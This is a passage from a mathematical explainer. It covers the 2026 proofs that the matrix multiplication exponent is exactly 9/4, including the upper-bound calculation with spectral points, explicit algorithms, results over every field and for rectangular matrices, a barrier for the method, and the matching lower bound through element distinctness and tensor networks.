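where p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = p. The three exponents may differ, so φ(T) may change when we reorder the legs of T. Amanov and colleagues keep track of all six orders separately. Li simplifies the calculation by taking the geometric mean of the six values, which we can call F(T). For a matrix product, F(⟨k,l,m⟩) = (klm)^(p/3).

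Let V(T) = F(T)^(3/p). Then V(⟨k,l,m⟩) equals the volume klm, so V extends volume to tensors that are not matrix products.

V also follows the rule for partial direct sums. Suppose that S consists of r parts, each isomorphic to S₁, which share one leg. The helper P(r,r) takes 2r − 1 multiplications, so the separation step turns 2r − 1 copies of S into r independent copies of S₁ ⊗ ⟨1,1,r⟩, and

r · F(S₁) · F(⟨1,1,r⟩) ≤ (2r − 1) · F(S).

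Since F(⟨1,1,r⟩) = r^(p/3), F(S) is more than half of r^(p/3) · F(S₁). Taking high tensor powers again removes the factor of one half and extends the result to unequal parts. Therefore, the value of V for a partial direct sum is at least the sum of its values for the parts.

Writing V(a,b) for the value of P(a,b), we now have four facts:

- V(a,1) = a, because P(a,1) is the matrix product ⟨a,1,1⟩.
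- V(a,b) = V(b,a), because the order of the legs no longer matters.
- 2V(a,b) ≥ V(a,b−1) + V(a,b+1), from the concavity step.
- V(a,3b+a−1) ≥ 3V(a,b), from the tripling step.

These are enough to show how fast V(a,a) must grow. Let Δ be the increase from V(a,b) to V(a,b+1). By concavity, later increases are no larger than Δ. Going from b to 3b + a − 1 takes 2b + a − 1 steps, so the total increase is at most (2b + a − 1)Δ. By tripling, it is at least 2V(a,b). Therefore

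V(a,b+1) / V(a,b) ≥ 1 + 2/(2b + a − 1).

Li describes the process behind this inequality, which starts with many copies of P(a,b+1). The concavity step turns half of them into P(a,b) and the other half into P(a,b+2). We leave the copies of P(a,b) alone and keep applying the step to the rest, so their lengths move up and down like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Copies that reach length 3b + a − 1 each turn into three copies of length b. A fraction 1/(2b + a − 1) of the copies reach that length, and each of those adds two extra copies, which gives the ratio above. For a = 2 and b = 1, the ratio is 5/3, in agreement with the table for a = 2, where three products of length 2 became five of length 1.

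To get from V(a,a) to V(a+1,a+1), we first lengthen one polynomial and then the other. The two ratios are 1 + 2/(3a − 1) and 1 + 2/(3a), and symmetry lets us apply the same inequality both times. Both are at least 1 + 2/(3a), so

V(a+1,a+1) / V(a,a) ≥ (1 + 2/(3a))² ≥ (1 + 1/a)^(4/3).

The last step uses Bernoulli's inequality, (1 + x)^(3/2) ≥ 1 + 3x/2, with x = 2/(3a). Since V(1,1) = 1 and (1 + 1/a) is (a + 1)/a, multiplying these ratios from 1 up to a − 1 gives

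V(a,a) ≥ a^(4/3).

Near the diagonal, each coefficient added to either polynomial increases the value by a fraction of at least about 2/(3a). This contributes a power of 2/3 for each polynomial, and since both get longer, the total power is 4/3.

It remains to compare this value with the cost. F is V to the power p/3, so F(P(a,a)) is at least a^(4p/9). The product of the six values of φ is the sixth power of their geometric mean, and is therefore at least a^(8p/3). Each of the six is at most 2a − 1, because that many multiplications are enough whichever way we order the legs. So

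a^(8p/3) ≤ (2a − 1)⁶ < 64a⁶.

If 8p/3 were greater than 6, the left side would eventually exceed 64a⁶. Therefore 8p/3 ≤ 6, so p ≤ 9/4 and ω ≤ 9/4.

For any fixed a, the same argument gives a weaker bound. Keeping the exact ratios instead of rounding them down to a^(4/3) gives the following bounds.

| Coefficients in each polynomial (a) | Bound on ω |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.737 |
| 3 | 2.641 |
| 10 | 2.493 |
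| 100 | 2.386 |
| 1,000 | 2.344 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.298 |
| Limit | 2.25 |

The first bound, for a = 2, is the one in the table of steps. The bound falls below 2.371177 when a is about 190. After that it approaches 9/4 slowly, because the effect of constant factors, such as the 2 in 2a − 1, on the exponent shrinks only in proportion to 1/log a.

### A proof without an algorithm

Amanov and colleagues summarize the argument as two reductions, one explicit and one not. Take the tensor product of 18 copies of P(a,a), three for each of the six orders of the legs. Interpolation computes this large tensor with (2a − 1)¹⁸ multiplications, and anyone can write down the formulas. The tensor also asymptotically restricts to the product of two square matrices of width a⁸. Together, the two reductions bound ω by

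18·log(2a − 1) / (8·log a),

which tends to 18/8 = 9/4.

The calculation shows that every spectral point permits the second reduction. The duality theorem then implies that the reduction exists, but doesn't give the linear maps that carry it out. Equivalently, if ω were greater than 9/4, some spectral point would have p > 9/4, which the inequalities rule out.

By the definition of ω, the theorem guarantees that for any γ > 0, there is a size n and a recipe that multiplies n-by-n matrices with at most n^(9/4+γ) multiplications. Applying the recipe to blocks, as Strassen did with his, gives an algorithm for matrices of every size. OpenAI's proof does not specify n or the recipe, but other researchers have since constructed explicit algorithms.

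The separation, concavity and tripling steps are explicit, and only the choice of how to combine them is not. For a = 2, the table gives a choice made by hand, which leads to actual algorithms, but with a much worse exponent.

### How 9/4 compares with 2.371177

The bound fell by 0.121177, from 2.371177 to 2.25. This is about 750 times the August improvement and about 28 times the combined progress of all the laser-method records between 1990 and August 2026. The last step alone, from the September bound of 2.258 to 2.25, is almost twice that combined progress.

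If every hidden constant were 1, multiplying matrices with 10⁶ rows would take about 3.16 × 10¹³ operations instead of about 1.69 × 10¹⁴, a reduction by a factor of 5.3. On the same assumption, the new bound halves the number of operations once matrices have about 305 rows, while the August improvement does so only at about 10¹⁸⁵⁸ rows.

### What was new in the proof

Much of the proof dates from the 1980s. Strassen introduced spectral points and proved the duality theorem, and the separation step uses the squared exponents of the laser method. Li describes that step as an asymmetric form of the method, in which the three legs have different numbers of blocks. Strassen also proved a result that covers both the concavity and tripling steps. If we cut two legs of a tensor into blocks, and every block below the diagonal is zero, the tensor degenerates to its diagonal blocks. In the tripling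 step, the three useful products are the diagonal blocks, and the spillover from the middle coefficients occupies the off-diagonal blocks.

The treatment of unequal parts comes from Schönhage's proof of the asymptotic sum inequality. According to Li, Strassen developed the theory of spectral points partly to understand that inequality better.

The helper was OpenAI's new idea for separating products. The October paper combined it with the concavity and tripling steps, and applied all three to whole polynomial products instead of truncated ones. Researchers had long known that polynomial products take few multiplications. But most of the terms of P(a,a) share their outputs with many other terms, and the laser method had no good way to use such terms. Li suggests that this is partly why researchers kept working with the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors, which contain far fewer of them.

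Duality is convenient but not essential, since Li also proves 9/4 with a modified version of the "value" that Coppersmith and Winograd used in 1990. The modified value is the largest factor, per copy, by which copies of a tensor can increase the volume of a matrix product. It satisfies the same four facts as V, so the same calculation gives a^(4/3) and therefore 9/4.

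## Independent proofs, explicit algorithms and the limit of the method

OpenAI's October proof shows that fast algorithms exist but does not give any explicitly. Within a month of its release on October 6, other researchers had constructed explicit algorithms and extended the bound to every field and to rectangular matrices. They had also shown that no combination of the proof's steps can give a bound below 9/4.

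### Packing c + 2 products into c

Shpilka (2026) explained the proof and gave an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Three days later, on October 30, Pass published a self-contained construction that gives an algorithm like Strassen's. For any exponent above 9/4, it provides fixed numbers v and r and a way to multiply v-by-v block matrices using r block products, where log r / log v is below that exponent.

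The construction starts with a polynomial A with a coefficients, which we want to multiply by c + 1 other polynomials, P₁ to P_(c+1), with b coefficients each. Instead of computing these c + 1 products directly, Pass forms c differences,

E_j = P_j − zP_(j+1),

each with b + 1 coefficients, and multiplies A by each of them. Shifting the results by increasing powers of z and adding them gives a telescoping sum, in which everything cancels except the two ends:

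AE₁ + zAE₂ + … + z^(c−1)AE_c = AP₁ − z^c·AP_(c+1).

If c is at least a + b − 1, the two ends do not overlap, so we can read off AP₁. Since AE₁ = AP₁ − zAP₂, we then get AP₂, and we get all the others in the same way.

So far this saves nothing, because the c longer polynomials have at least as many coefficients in total as the c + 1 shorter ones. The saving comes from the gap between the two ends. AP₁ stops at the power a + b − 2 and the other end starts at the power c, so if c is at least a + 2b − 1, at least b positions between them are empty. Pass uses them for one more product, AQ, where Q has a + b − 1 coefficients. Pass adds one coefficient of Q, multiplied by ε, to each E_j at the power b. This doesn't make any E_j longer, because its top coefficient is already at that power. The telescoping sum gains the term εz^b·AQ, and b of the coefficients of AQ fall in the gap, where dividing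 by ε recovers them exactly. These b coefficients are the middle product that also appears in OpenAI's tripling step. The other coefficients of AQ overlap with the two ends, but they vanish as ε goes to zero.

With a = b = 2 and c = 5, the sum looks like this once we ignore the vanishing terms:

| Powers of z | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | AP₁ |
| 3 and 4 | ε times the two middle coefficients of AQ |
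| 5 to 7 | −AP₆ |

Five products of A with polynomials of length 3 give six products with polynomials of length 2 and one middle product. The five take 5 × 4 = 20 scalar multiplications by interpolation, whereas computing the seven separately would take 7 × 3 = 21.

If c = 1 and the shift is a + 2b − 1 places instead of one, the packing is OpenAI's tripling step. A larger c spreads the extra length thinly over many polynomials, so the construction does not need the concavity step to produce long polynomials. For example, 300 products of polynomials of length 101 give 302 products of polynomials of length 100. Increasing the length by 1 percent thus gives two thirds of a percent more products, the same ratio as in OpenAI's calculation.

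### Several variables at once

A gain of two products in 300 is too small to use directly, because later steps of the construction lose constant factors. Pass therefore amplifies the gain by using polynomials in several variables and applying the packing in each variable.

Suppose c = 4 and there are two variables, x and y. We arrange 36 polynomials, all to be multiplied by A, in a six-by-six table. Packing each column in x reduces the six rows to four, and packing each row in y reduces the six columns to four. We compute the 16 remaining products and undo the packings in reverse order to get all 36 results. With 2d variables, c^(2d) products give (c+2)^(2d) results.

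Each result has a shape, which is either a full product or a middle product in each variable. The next round can use only results whose shape matches the starting products. To balance the two kinds, half of the variables use a dual packing, which swaps the second input with the output and so gives c + 1 middle products and one full product. In the table with 36 entries, 26 then have the right shape. In general, at least one in d + 1 results has the right shape, so the loss is at most a factor of d + 1, which grows far more slowly than the gain of ((c+2)/c)^(2d).

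### A recipe of Strassen's kind

All of these products still share the left polynomial A, but a matrix recipe needs products with independent left inputs. Suppose that w products have the right shape. Pass encodes the w left inputs A₁, A₂, … in one polynomial A(ξ) in a new variable ξ, with A(i) = Aᵢ. Each right input Bᵢ is a row of w polynomials, and a second polynomial B′ᵢ(ξ) has these polynomials as its values at the points i + εj, for j from 0 to w − 1.

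For a given i, these points are all different, so the entries of the row can take any values. But the points all approach i as ε goes to zero, and the left input at i is Aᵢ. The product of A(ξ) and B′ᵢ(ξ) has degree at most 2w − 2 in ξ, so its values at 2w − 1 points determine it. At each point, the w products have the same left input, A(ξ), so the packing applies. Making the left inputs independent therefore adds a factor of slightly less than 2. OpenAI's coding agent Codex suggested the points i + εj after Pass asked it to prove this step with Reed–Muller decoding, a technique from error-correcting codes.

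We can now compute w products with w columns each from 2w − 1 products with only c^(2d) columns each. When d is large, w is much greater than c^(2d), so the matrices are narrower. Exchanging the inputs and the output gives the same reduction for the rows and for the inner dimension. The tensor product of the three versions shrinks the matrices in all three dimensions, but the polynomials in their entries become longer.

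The full algorithm repeats this. It starts with a large matrix of ordinary numbers, which are polynomials of length 1, and each round makes the matrices smaller and the polynomials longer. After enough rounds, the matrices have a small fixed size and their entries are long polynomials, which we can multiply efficiently by interpolation. A last interpolation removes ε and leaves an exact algorithm with rational coefficients, which we can apply recursively to blocks, as Strassen did.

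### How low the exponent gets

Each round increases the length of the polynomials by a factor of about 1 + 3/(c−1). They have 6d variables in total, so the cost of the final interpolation grows by that factor to the power 6d. Making the left inputs independent costs up to another factor of 64 per round, a factor of 2 for each of the three dimensions in each of two steps. Meanwhile, the width of the matrices falls by a factor of about (1 + 2/c)^(4d). The exponent is the logarithm of the cost divided by the logarithm of the width. As d grows, the factor of 64 matters less and less, and the exponent approaches

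(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c−1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

| c | Exponent approached |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.495 |
| 9 | 2.380 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 20 | 2.307 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |
| Limit | 2.25 |

For large c, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so their ratio tends to 3/2 and the exponent to 9/4. Packing 12 products into 10 already gives an exponent below 2.371177 and every other bound from the laser method.

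Pass's algorithm also works entirely with integers, whereas OpenAI's theorem assumes exact complex arithmetic, which a computer cannot carry out in general. For integer matrices, it uses O(n^(9/4+γ)) integer operations for any γ > 0, and the length of the intermediate numbers is at most a constant multiple of the input numbers' length plus a constant multiple of log n. Aristotle, an AI system that writes formal proofs, formalized the result in about 3,600 lines of Lean, compared with about 20,700 in OpenAI's formalization of 9/4.

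### Why nobody will run it

Pass describes the algorithm as "galactic", meaning that its hidden constants are enormous. By the formulas in the proof, the exponent at c = 20 approaches 2.307, but only for very large d. For smaller d, the factor of 64 and the loss of all but one in d + 1 products outweigh the gain. The exponent first drops below 2.371177 when d is about 1,600, and the algorithm then multiplies matrices more than 10^8,600 entries wide, a number far larger than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

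A more careful construction could lower these numbers, but constant factors slow the convergence here, as they do in OpenAI's calculation. So far, the new exponents have been useful in theoretical work, where they immediately lower the exponents of other algorithms that include matrix multiplication as a step.

### Proofs over every field

OpenAI stated its October theorem for the complex numbers. The proof uses a finite Fourier transform to separate products that share an input. This transform relies on roots of 1, and some fields have too few of them. In the field with two elements, 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0, the only square root of 1 is 1. Codes and cryptography often use such fields, so it matters whether the bound holds there.

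It does. On October 7, the day after OpenAI's release, Sela Navot, Kunal Marwaha and the team of Amanov and colleagues each published a Lean proof of 9/4 for every field. Lü (2026), in *Polynomial Separation of a Shared Tensor Leg and Matrix Multiplication*, followed on October 12 with a written proof. It replaces the Fourier transform with ordinary polynomial multiplication, which works the same way in every characteristic. (The characteristic of a field is how many 1s one has to add to get 0, or zero if no number of them is enough.)

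Small fields cause a second problem, because interpolation needs a different point for every coefficient of the product, and a field with two elements has only two points. Amanov and colleagues solve this by adding a formal variable to the field. The resulting fractions of polynomials form an infinite field, which has enough points, and a recipe that uses these fractions is a valid approximate recipe over the original field. They also had to avoid the Clebsch–Gordan rule, which can fail in characteristic 2. The direct cancellation argument for the concavity step also works in characteristic 2.

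Another proof, *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026), appeared in November. It uses a helper to separate products that share a leg, and this helper has the same border rank as the one that Amanov and colleagues use.

Going from complex to rational numbers is easier. The conditions on a recipe are polynomial equations with rational coefficients. If they have a solution in complex numbers, they also have one in a number field F, which extends the rationals by finitely many algebraic numbers. Each multiplication in F takes at most D² rational multiplications, where D is the degree of F. Since D stays fixed when we take higher powers of the recipe, the exponent does not change. *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights* (2026) uses this argument because its algorithm multiplies integer matrices and its running time includes every bit operation.

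### Rectangular matrices

That paper is about finding the shortest route between every two points of a network, which requires multiplying rectangular matrices. With the laser method, multiplying an n-by-n^k matrix by an n^k-by-n matrix was known to need only about n² operations for k up to 0.321334. OpenAI's September paper raised this limit to 0.465. *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products* (Uznański, 2026) then raised it to 1/2 in characteristic zero, and Amanov and colleagues proved the same result for every field. For n = 1,000,000, the shared dimension can now be as large as 1,000, ignoring constants.

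A bound for square matrices does not automatically give good bounds for other shapes. The final calculation for 9/4 averages over all orders of the three legs, which discards the information about which dimension is long. Uznański keeps it. For a spectral point with φ(⟨k,l,m⟩) = k^(p₁) · l^(p₂) · m^(p₃), the result in the form that Amanov and colleagues give it is

4(p₁yz + p₂xz + p₃xy) ≤ (x + y + z)²

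for all positive x, y and z. To prove it, they apply the concavity and tripling steps to polynomials whose lengths grow in the proportions of x, y and z, instead of growing equally.

Setting x = y = z = 1 gives 4(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) ≤ 9, which is the bound of 9/4 for square matrices. For the product of an n-by-n^k and an n^k-by-n matrix, the exponent is the largest value of p₁ + kp₂ + p₃ over all spectral points. Setting x = z = k and y = 1 gives 4k(p₁ + kp₂ + p₃) ≤ (2k + 1)², so the exponent is at most

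1 + k + 1/(4k).

At k = 1/2 this equals 2, the lowest possible value. A smaller k cannot make the product harder, so the exponent is exactly 2 for every k up to 1/2. For k above 1/2, the new bounds compare with the earlier ones as follows.

| k | Earlier bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.709 | 2.092 (OpenAI, September) | 2.0617 |
| 1 | 2.258 (OpenAI, September) | 2.25 |
| 2 | 3.250035 (Alman and colleagues) | 3.125 |

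The same inequality covers products ⟨n^a, n^b, n^c⟩ of any shape. If c is the smallest of the three exponents and c(a + b) ≤ ab, the product takes about n^(a+b) operations. This is the number of entries in the largest matrix involved, so no algorithm can improve on it. For example, multiplying an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix takes about n⁴ operations.

### Why these steps cannot give less than 9/4

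Proofs posted in two GitHub repositories on October 7 and 10 show that this kind of calculation cannot give a better bound for square matrices. Amanov and colleagues then proved a stronger result that covers every way of combining the steps and every matrix shape. The steps are interpolation, separation, concavity and tripling. A combination may chain them, place them side by side, take tensor products, reorder the legs and pass to high powers.

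Their proof assigns a number F* to every expression built from polynomial products, in such a way that no permitted step increases it. For a polynomial product whose legs have lengths x, y and z, the smallest of which is m,

F* = ((3m − 1)/2)^(1/4) · ((x + y + z − m)/2)^(3/4).

F* is additive under direct sums and multiplicative under tensor products, as a spectral point is. For a partial direct sum, the 4/3 powers of the values of F* add.

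The product of a constant and a polynomial with n coefficients has legs of lengths 1, n and n, so its F* is n^(3/4). The matrix product ⟨n,n,n⟩ is a tensor product of three such pieces, one for each order of the leg lengths, so its F* is n^(9/4). The F* of r separate multiplications is r. The permitted steps cannot increase F*, so if they lead from r multiplications to ⟨n,n,n⟩, then r is at least n^(9/4). The bound log r / log n is therefore never below 9/4.

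For a linear polynomial, the concavity and tripling steps each lose less than 2 percent of the total 4/3 power of F*. This power is 2, 3.393, 4.750 and 6.107 for P(2,1), P(2,2), P(2,3) and P(2,4), respectively. The concavity step turns two copies of P(2,2), which total 6.786, into P(2,1) and P(2,3), which total 6.750. The tripling step turns P(2,4) into three products with a value of 2 each, reducing the total from 6.107 to 6. Interpolation loses more, because P(a,a) takes 2a − 1 multiplications but its F* is only (3a − 1)/2. That loss is at most about a quarter, a constant factor whose effect on the exponent disappears as a grows.

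Similar functions show that these steps cannot improve the rectangular bounds either. Amanov and colleagues also give a test for new reductions. Adding one can lead to a bound below 9/4 only if it increases F* for some order of the legs. Several known reductions fail this test, including Strassen's method for extracting about 3n²/4 independent multiplications from ⟨n,n,n⟩ and more general versions of the concavity and tripling steps.

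The kind of limit that rules out bounds below 2.16805 for the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors does not explain why the method stops at 9/4. Matthias Christandl, Péter Vrana and Jeroen Zuiddam had proved in general that no reduction from powers of a tensor gives a bound on ω below twice the tensor's irreversibility. The irreversibility is the logarithm of the number of multiplications needed to build a high power of the tensor, divided by the logarithm of the number that can be recovered from it. For the polynomial product P(a,a), this limit is at most 2·log(2a − 1)/log a. At a = 1,000,000 that is 2.10, while OpenAI's calculation gives only 2.298. The polynomial products therefore left room for a much better bound, and the obstacle was the known ways of converting them into matrix products.

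### A limit on a method is not a lower bound

The barrier applies only to proofs that use the listed steps. A faster algorithm could use a new relation between polynomial products, or something unrelated to them. The laser method's limit of 2.3078 was similarly restricted, and OpenAI got below it in September with steps that the limit did not cover. Pass notes that the packing argument also works for other families of products, and that efficient enough packings would give exponents arbitrarily close to 2.

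Amanov and colleagues noted that ω would be exactly 9/4 if some spectral point agreed with their function F* on the polynomial and matrix products. F* itself satisfies the rules of a spectral point only for the listed steps and only on expressions built from polynomial products, whereas a spectral point must satisfy them for every tensor and every reduction. The researchers did not know whether such a spectral point exists, so in October the exponent could still have been anywhere from 2 to 9/4. OpenAI's November theorem closed that range with a lower bound that holds for every algorithm.

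## The November 2026 proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4

On November 24, OpenAI proved that no matrix multiplication algorithm has an exponent below 9/4. Its paper, *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, shows that ω = 9/4 over every field. Until then, no one had ruled out that the exponent depends on the field's characteristic.

The paper also shows that, for every n ≥ 2, any arithmetic circuit that computes the product of two n-by-n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions in total, not counting multiplications by constants, however many additions it uses. An arithmetic circuit is a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, each applied to inputs, constants or earlier results. Maier quotes the paper's statement that the exponent exceeds that of the output size, n^2, "by exactly one quarter". For n = 10,000, the extra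 factor n^(1/4) is 10.

### The earlier lower bounds

Markus Bläser had proved that about 2.5n² multiplications are necessary, and the other general lower bounds were also close to n². The older methods could hardly prove more. The substitution method, for example, fixes an input so that a factor in some multiplication becomes zero, which removes one multiplication and one input. Two n-by-n matrices have only 2n² inputs, so this method can't prove a bound larger than a constant multiple of n².

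Flattening is limited in a similar way. It turns ⟨n,n,n⟩ into a matrix with n² rows, whose rank is at most n², so the method gives only ω ≥ 2. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* derives this bound over every field.

For small matrices, Bläser's bound is still the better one. The new bound overtakes it at n = 625, where n^(1/4) is 5.

| n | 2.5n² | n^(9/4)/2 |
|---|---|---|
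| 100 | 25,000 | 15,812 |
| 625 | 976,563 | 976,563 |
| 10,000 | 250 million | 500 million |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| 100,000,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

The theorem also gives a lower bound for a single polynomial, the sum of aᵢⱼbⱼₖcₖᵢ over all i, j and k. Its derivatives with respect to the c's are the entries of AB. Walter Baur and Strassen showed in 1983 that computing a polynomial and all its derivatives takes at most about three times as many multiplications as computing it alone. This polynomial therefore needs at least about n^(9/4)/6 multiplications. It has N = 3n² variables, so the bound grows like N^(9/8), faster than the number of variables.

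The polynomial above has degree 3. As recently as October, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) described a superlinear lower bound for an explicit polynomial of degree 4 as out of reach.

### From the exponent to a bound for every n

If the tensor ⟨n,n,n⟩ has rank r, Strassen's recursion gives ω ≤ log r / log n. Since ω = 9/4, r is at least n^(9/4) for every n, with no hidden constant.

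The factor of one half arises because rank counts only products of a weighted sum of A's entries and a weighted sum of B's entries. A general circuit may mix the two matrices in one factor. Shmuel Winograd used this in 1968 to compute inner products:

(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂.

We can compute a₁a₂ once for a whole row of A and b₁b₂ once for a whole column of B, so for large matrices this nearly halves the number of multiplications. (It requires the entries to commute, so we cannot apply it to blocks as Strassen did with his recipe.)

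Mixing entries of A and B in the same factor can at most halve the number of multiplications. When we expand a product of two such factors, the terms that combine A with B come from two products of the kind counted in the rank. A circuit with L multiplications therefore gives a rank of at most 2L. Since the rank is at least n^(9/4), L is at least n^(9/4)/2.

### Testing whether all words are different

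The lower bound on ω comes from a different problem, element distinctness. Given a list of words, each a string of bits, the task is to decide whether they are all different. OpenAI's proof measures how large a tensor network must be to solve this problem.

A tensor network is a graph with a small table of numbers at each node. In OpenAI's networks, each wire carries one bit and each node has at most three wires, so a table has at most eight entries. To evaluate the network, we give the internal wires the values 0 and 1 in every possible combination. For each combination, we multiply the entries that the wires select at the nodes. Then we add up the products.

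Boolean circuits, which are made of gates such as AND and OR, are a special case of tensor networks. We replace each gate with a node whose table contains a 1 where the output bit is correct for the two input bits and a 0 elsewhere. Where a wire branches, we insert a node that forces its three bits to be equal. Only one combination of internal values is consistent with a given input, so the sum has a single nonzero term. General tensor networks can do more, because their tables may contain any numbers from the field and the terms may cancel. This makes lower bounds harder to prove for them than for circuits.

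The lists in the proof have 2^w words of 2w bits each. For w = 20, that is about a million words of 40 bits, or 42 million bits in total. One way to test a list is to sort it and compare neighbouring words. The best sorting networks need a number of comparisons proportional to w·2^w, and each comparison takes a number of gates proportional to w. Since the list has 2w·2^w bits, the number of gates per input bit is roughly proportional to w.

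OpenAI proved that the computation needed per bit is at least w^η for some fixed η > 0 and all sufficiently large w. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) points out that the proof does not give a value for η. The bound may therefore be far below the computation that sorting uses.

The bound also holds when one network tests many lists at once and shares work between them. This does not follow from the bound for a single list. Schönhage showed how much sharing can save with an example of two matrix products that take less work to compute together than separately. Fast matrix multiplication depends on such savings.

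### How a faster algorithm would lead to a contradiction

The proof assumes that ω is below 9/4 and derives networks that are too cheap to exist:

1. Suppose that some algorithm has an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin.
2. Start with a tensor network that tests distinctness, such as one based on sorting.
3. Use the assumed algorithm to replace the network with a cheaper one that performs the same test.
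4. Repeat the compression until the cost per input bit falls below w^η.

The last network contradicts the lower bound for distinctness, so the assumed algorithm cannot exist.

Because η is unknown, the compression must be able to reduce the work per bit below every positive power of w. Suppose, for illustration, that each round reduced the work per bit from w^e to w^(e/2). Starting from w, seven rounds would give w^(1/128), which is below w^0.01. Repeating the compression lets a lower bound for distinctness that is only a power of log n above linear, for a list of n bits, rule out a range of matrix multiplication exponents.

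Matrix multiplication can save space in a network because it is itself a small network. Consider the sum of aᵢⱼbⱼₖcₖᵢ again, with one node for each of the three matrices. Each pair of matrices shares an index, so the three nodes form a triangle. If each index has n possible values, the three wires together carry 3·log n bits. An algorithm with r multiplications rewrites this sum as

Σ uₛ(A)·vₛ(B)·wₛ(C), with s running from 1 to r,

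where uₛ(A), vₛ(B) and wₛ(C) are weighted sums of the entries of A, B and C. The three nodes now share a single index s, which carries log r bits. The schoolbook method has r = n³ and saves nothing. Strassen's recipe for n = 2 reduces the 3 bits to log 7, or about 2.81, and with the best algorithms for large n, the number approaches ω·log n.

This replacement alone does not compress a distinctness test, because a sorting network does not consist of matrix products. Most of OpenAI's paper is about putting the network into a suitable form. Maier mentions special "sphere tensors", as well as sorting and table lookup inside the networks.

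### The tripod and the number 9/4

The compression uses a geometric measure that OpenAI calls the "price" of a tensor. According to Maier, the price behaves like a distance between the locations of shared indices. For matrix multiplication, the indices i, j and k are three points, and the matrices A, B and C correspond to the sides of the triangle they form.

Any three distances that satisfy the triangle inequality fit a tripod, which has three arms that meet at a centre. The path between two outer points runs along two arms, so each distance is the sum of two arm lengths. Distances of 3, 4 and 5 give arms of length 1, 2 and 3, and three equal distances of 2 give three arms of length 1.

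In a product of square matrices, all three indices take the same number of values. Maier reports that the critical configuration is the tripod with three equal arms, and that it gives a ratio of exactly 9/4, but leaves out the calculation.

The October inequality for rectangular matrices also gives 9/4 when x, y and z, the three positive numbers that set the relative lengths of the polynomials, are equal. Maier does not identify these numbers with the arms of the tripod, and the similarity between the formulas does not mean that the two proofs use the same geometry.

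### What the Lean proof covers

OpenAI formalized in Lean the theorem that the exponent equals 9/4 over every field. The formal statement is short, and Maier describes its definitions. An algorithm is a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications applied to constants, inputs and earlier results, and each operation counts as one step. The exponent is the infimum of the growth rates that such algorithms can achieve.

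Each output must equal the correct entry of the matrix product as a polynomial. Over an infinite field, this is the same as giving the correct value for every input, but over a finite field it is a stronger requirement. For example, x² and x are different polynomials, but in the field with two elements they have the same value at both 0 and 1. The theorem therefore does not cover a program over a finite field whose outputs have the correct value for every input but differ from the correct entries as polynomials.

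The formal model leaves out division, which OpenAI's written theorem allows. Strassen showed in 1973 that division makes no difference to the exponent over an infinite field. His argument has three steps:

- Shift the inputs by constants chosen so that no denominator is zero when the new variables are all zero. The part of the result that has degree 2 in the new variables is still the product of the two matrices.
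- Replace every quotient with a power series, as in 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + …, and discard all terms of degree above 2. They cannot affect the degree-2 part of the result.
- Compute the remaining parts by multiplication. If q = u/v, then u = qv, and the degree-2 parts satisfy u₂ = q₀v₂ + q₁v₁ + q₂v₀. Since q₀ and v₀ are constants, q₁v₁ is the only product that counts, and the equation then gives q₂.

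Each division thus becomes one multiplication, plus some additions and multiplications by constants. The first step needs an infinite field because a nonzero polynomial can vanish at every point of a finite field, as x² + x does over the field with two elements. A lower bound proved over an infinite field still applies to any finite field it contains, because a circuit over the finite field also works over the infinite one.

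The Lean proof does not include the bound of n^(9/4)/2 for each n. That bound follows from the formal result through Strassen's recursion, the removal of divisions, and the comparison between multiplications and rank.

On December 5, Go Check Yourself, a website that audits mathematical proofs, rebuilt OpenAI's formalization from its source files and confirmed it with two separate checking programs, one in C++ and the other in Rust. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no placeholders for missing steps. The proof and its dependencies, excluding Lean's standard mathematics library, total 257,771 lines, compared with about 20,700 for OpenAI's October proof. About two thirds of these lines are in files needed for the distinctness bound.

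In the written paper, OpenAI relies on two companion papers for a step towards the distinctness bound. The Lean formalization proves that bound without them, so a mistake in either paper would not affect the formalized theorem.

### What the earlier results contributed

OpenAI's October proof had established the upper bound of 9/4, and by the time OpenAI released the November paper, several teams had proved that ω ≤ 9/4 over every field. Only the matching lower bound, ω ≥ 9/4, was missing.

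The barrier that Amanov and colleagues proved on October 22 applied only to certain ways of combining polynomial products, though it had made 9/4 look like a natural place for improvements to stop. OpenAI's lower bound comes from distinctness and tensor networks, and nothing in Maier's account suggests that the argument used the barrier or that the barrier guided OpenAI's model.

The November proof, as Maier describes it, does not use the bound of 2.371177. The October theorem had already replaced that bound with 9/4, and the proof of the lower bound concerns algorithms with exponents below 9/4. The older methods had stalled near 2.37 because of their own limits, since OpenAI's September technique obtained 2.3212 from a tensor that Strassen had used in 1986. Maier suggests instead that the new theorem explains the stall, since the true exponent is not 2.

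Together, the October and November results show that ω = 9/4. By Strassen's duality theorem, ω is the largest exponent p that any spectral point assigns to matrix multiplication, so there must be a spectral point with p = 9/4. The spectral points that mathematicians have constructed explicitly give at most 2, so others exist.

We can even determine the value of this unknown spectral point for every matrix product. In the October inequality, 4(p₁yz + p₂xz + p₃xy) ≤ (x + y + z)², the two sides are equal at x = y = z = 1. The right-hand side minus the left-hand side is never negative, so it has a minimum there, and its derivatives must be zero. This gives p₂ + p₃ = 3/2, and the same for the other two pairs. Therefore p₁, p₂ and p₃ are all 3/4, and

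φ(⟨k,l,m⟩) = (klm)^(3/4).

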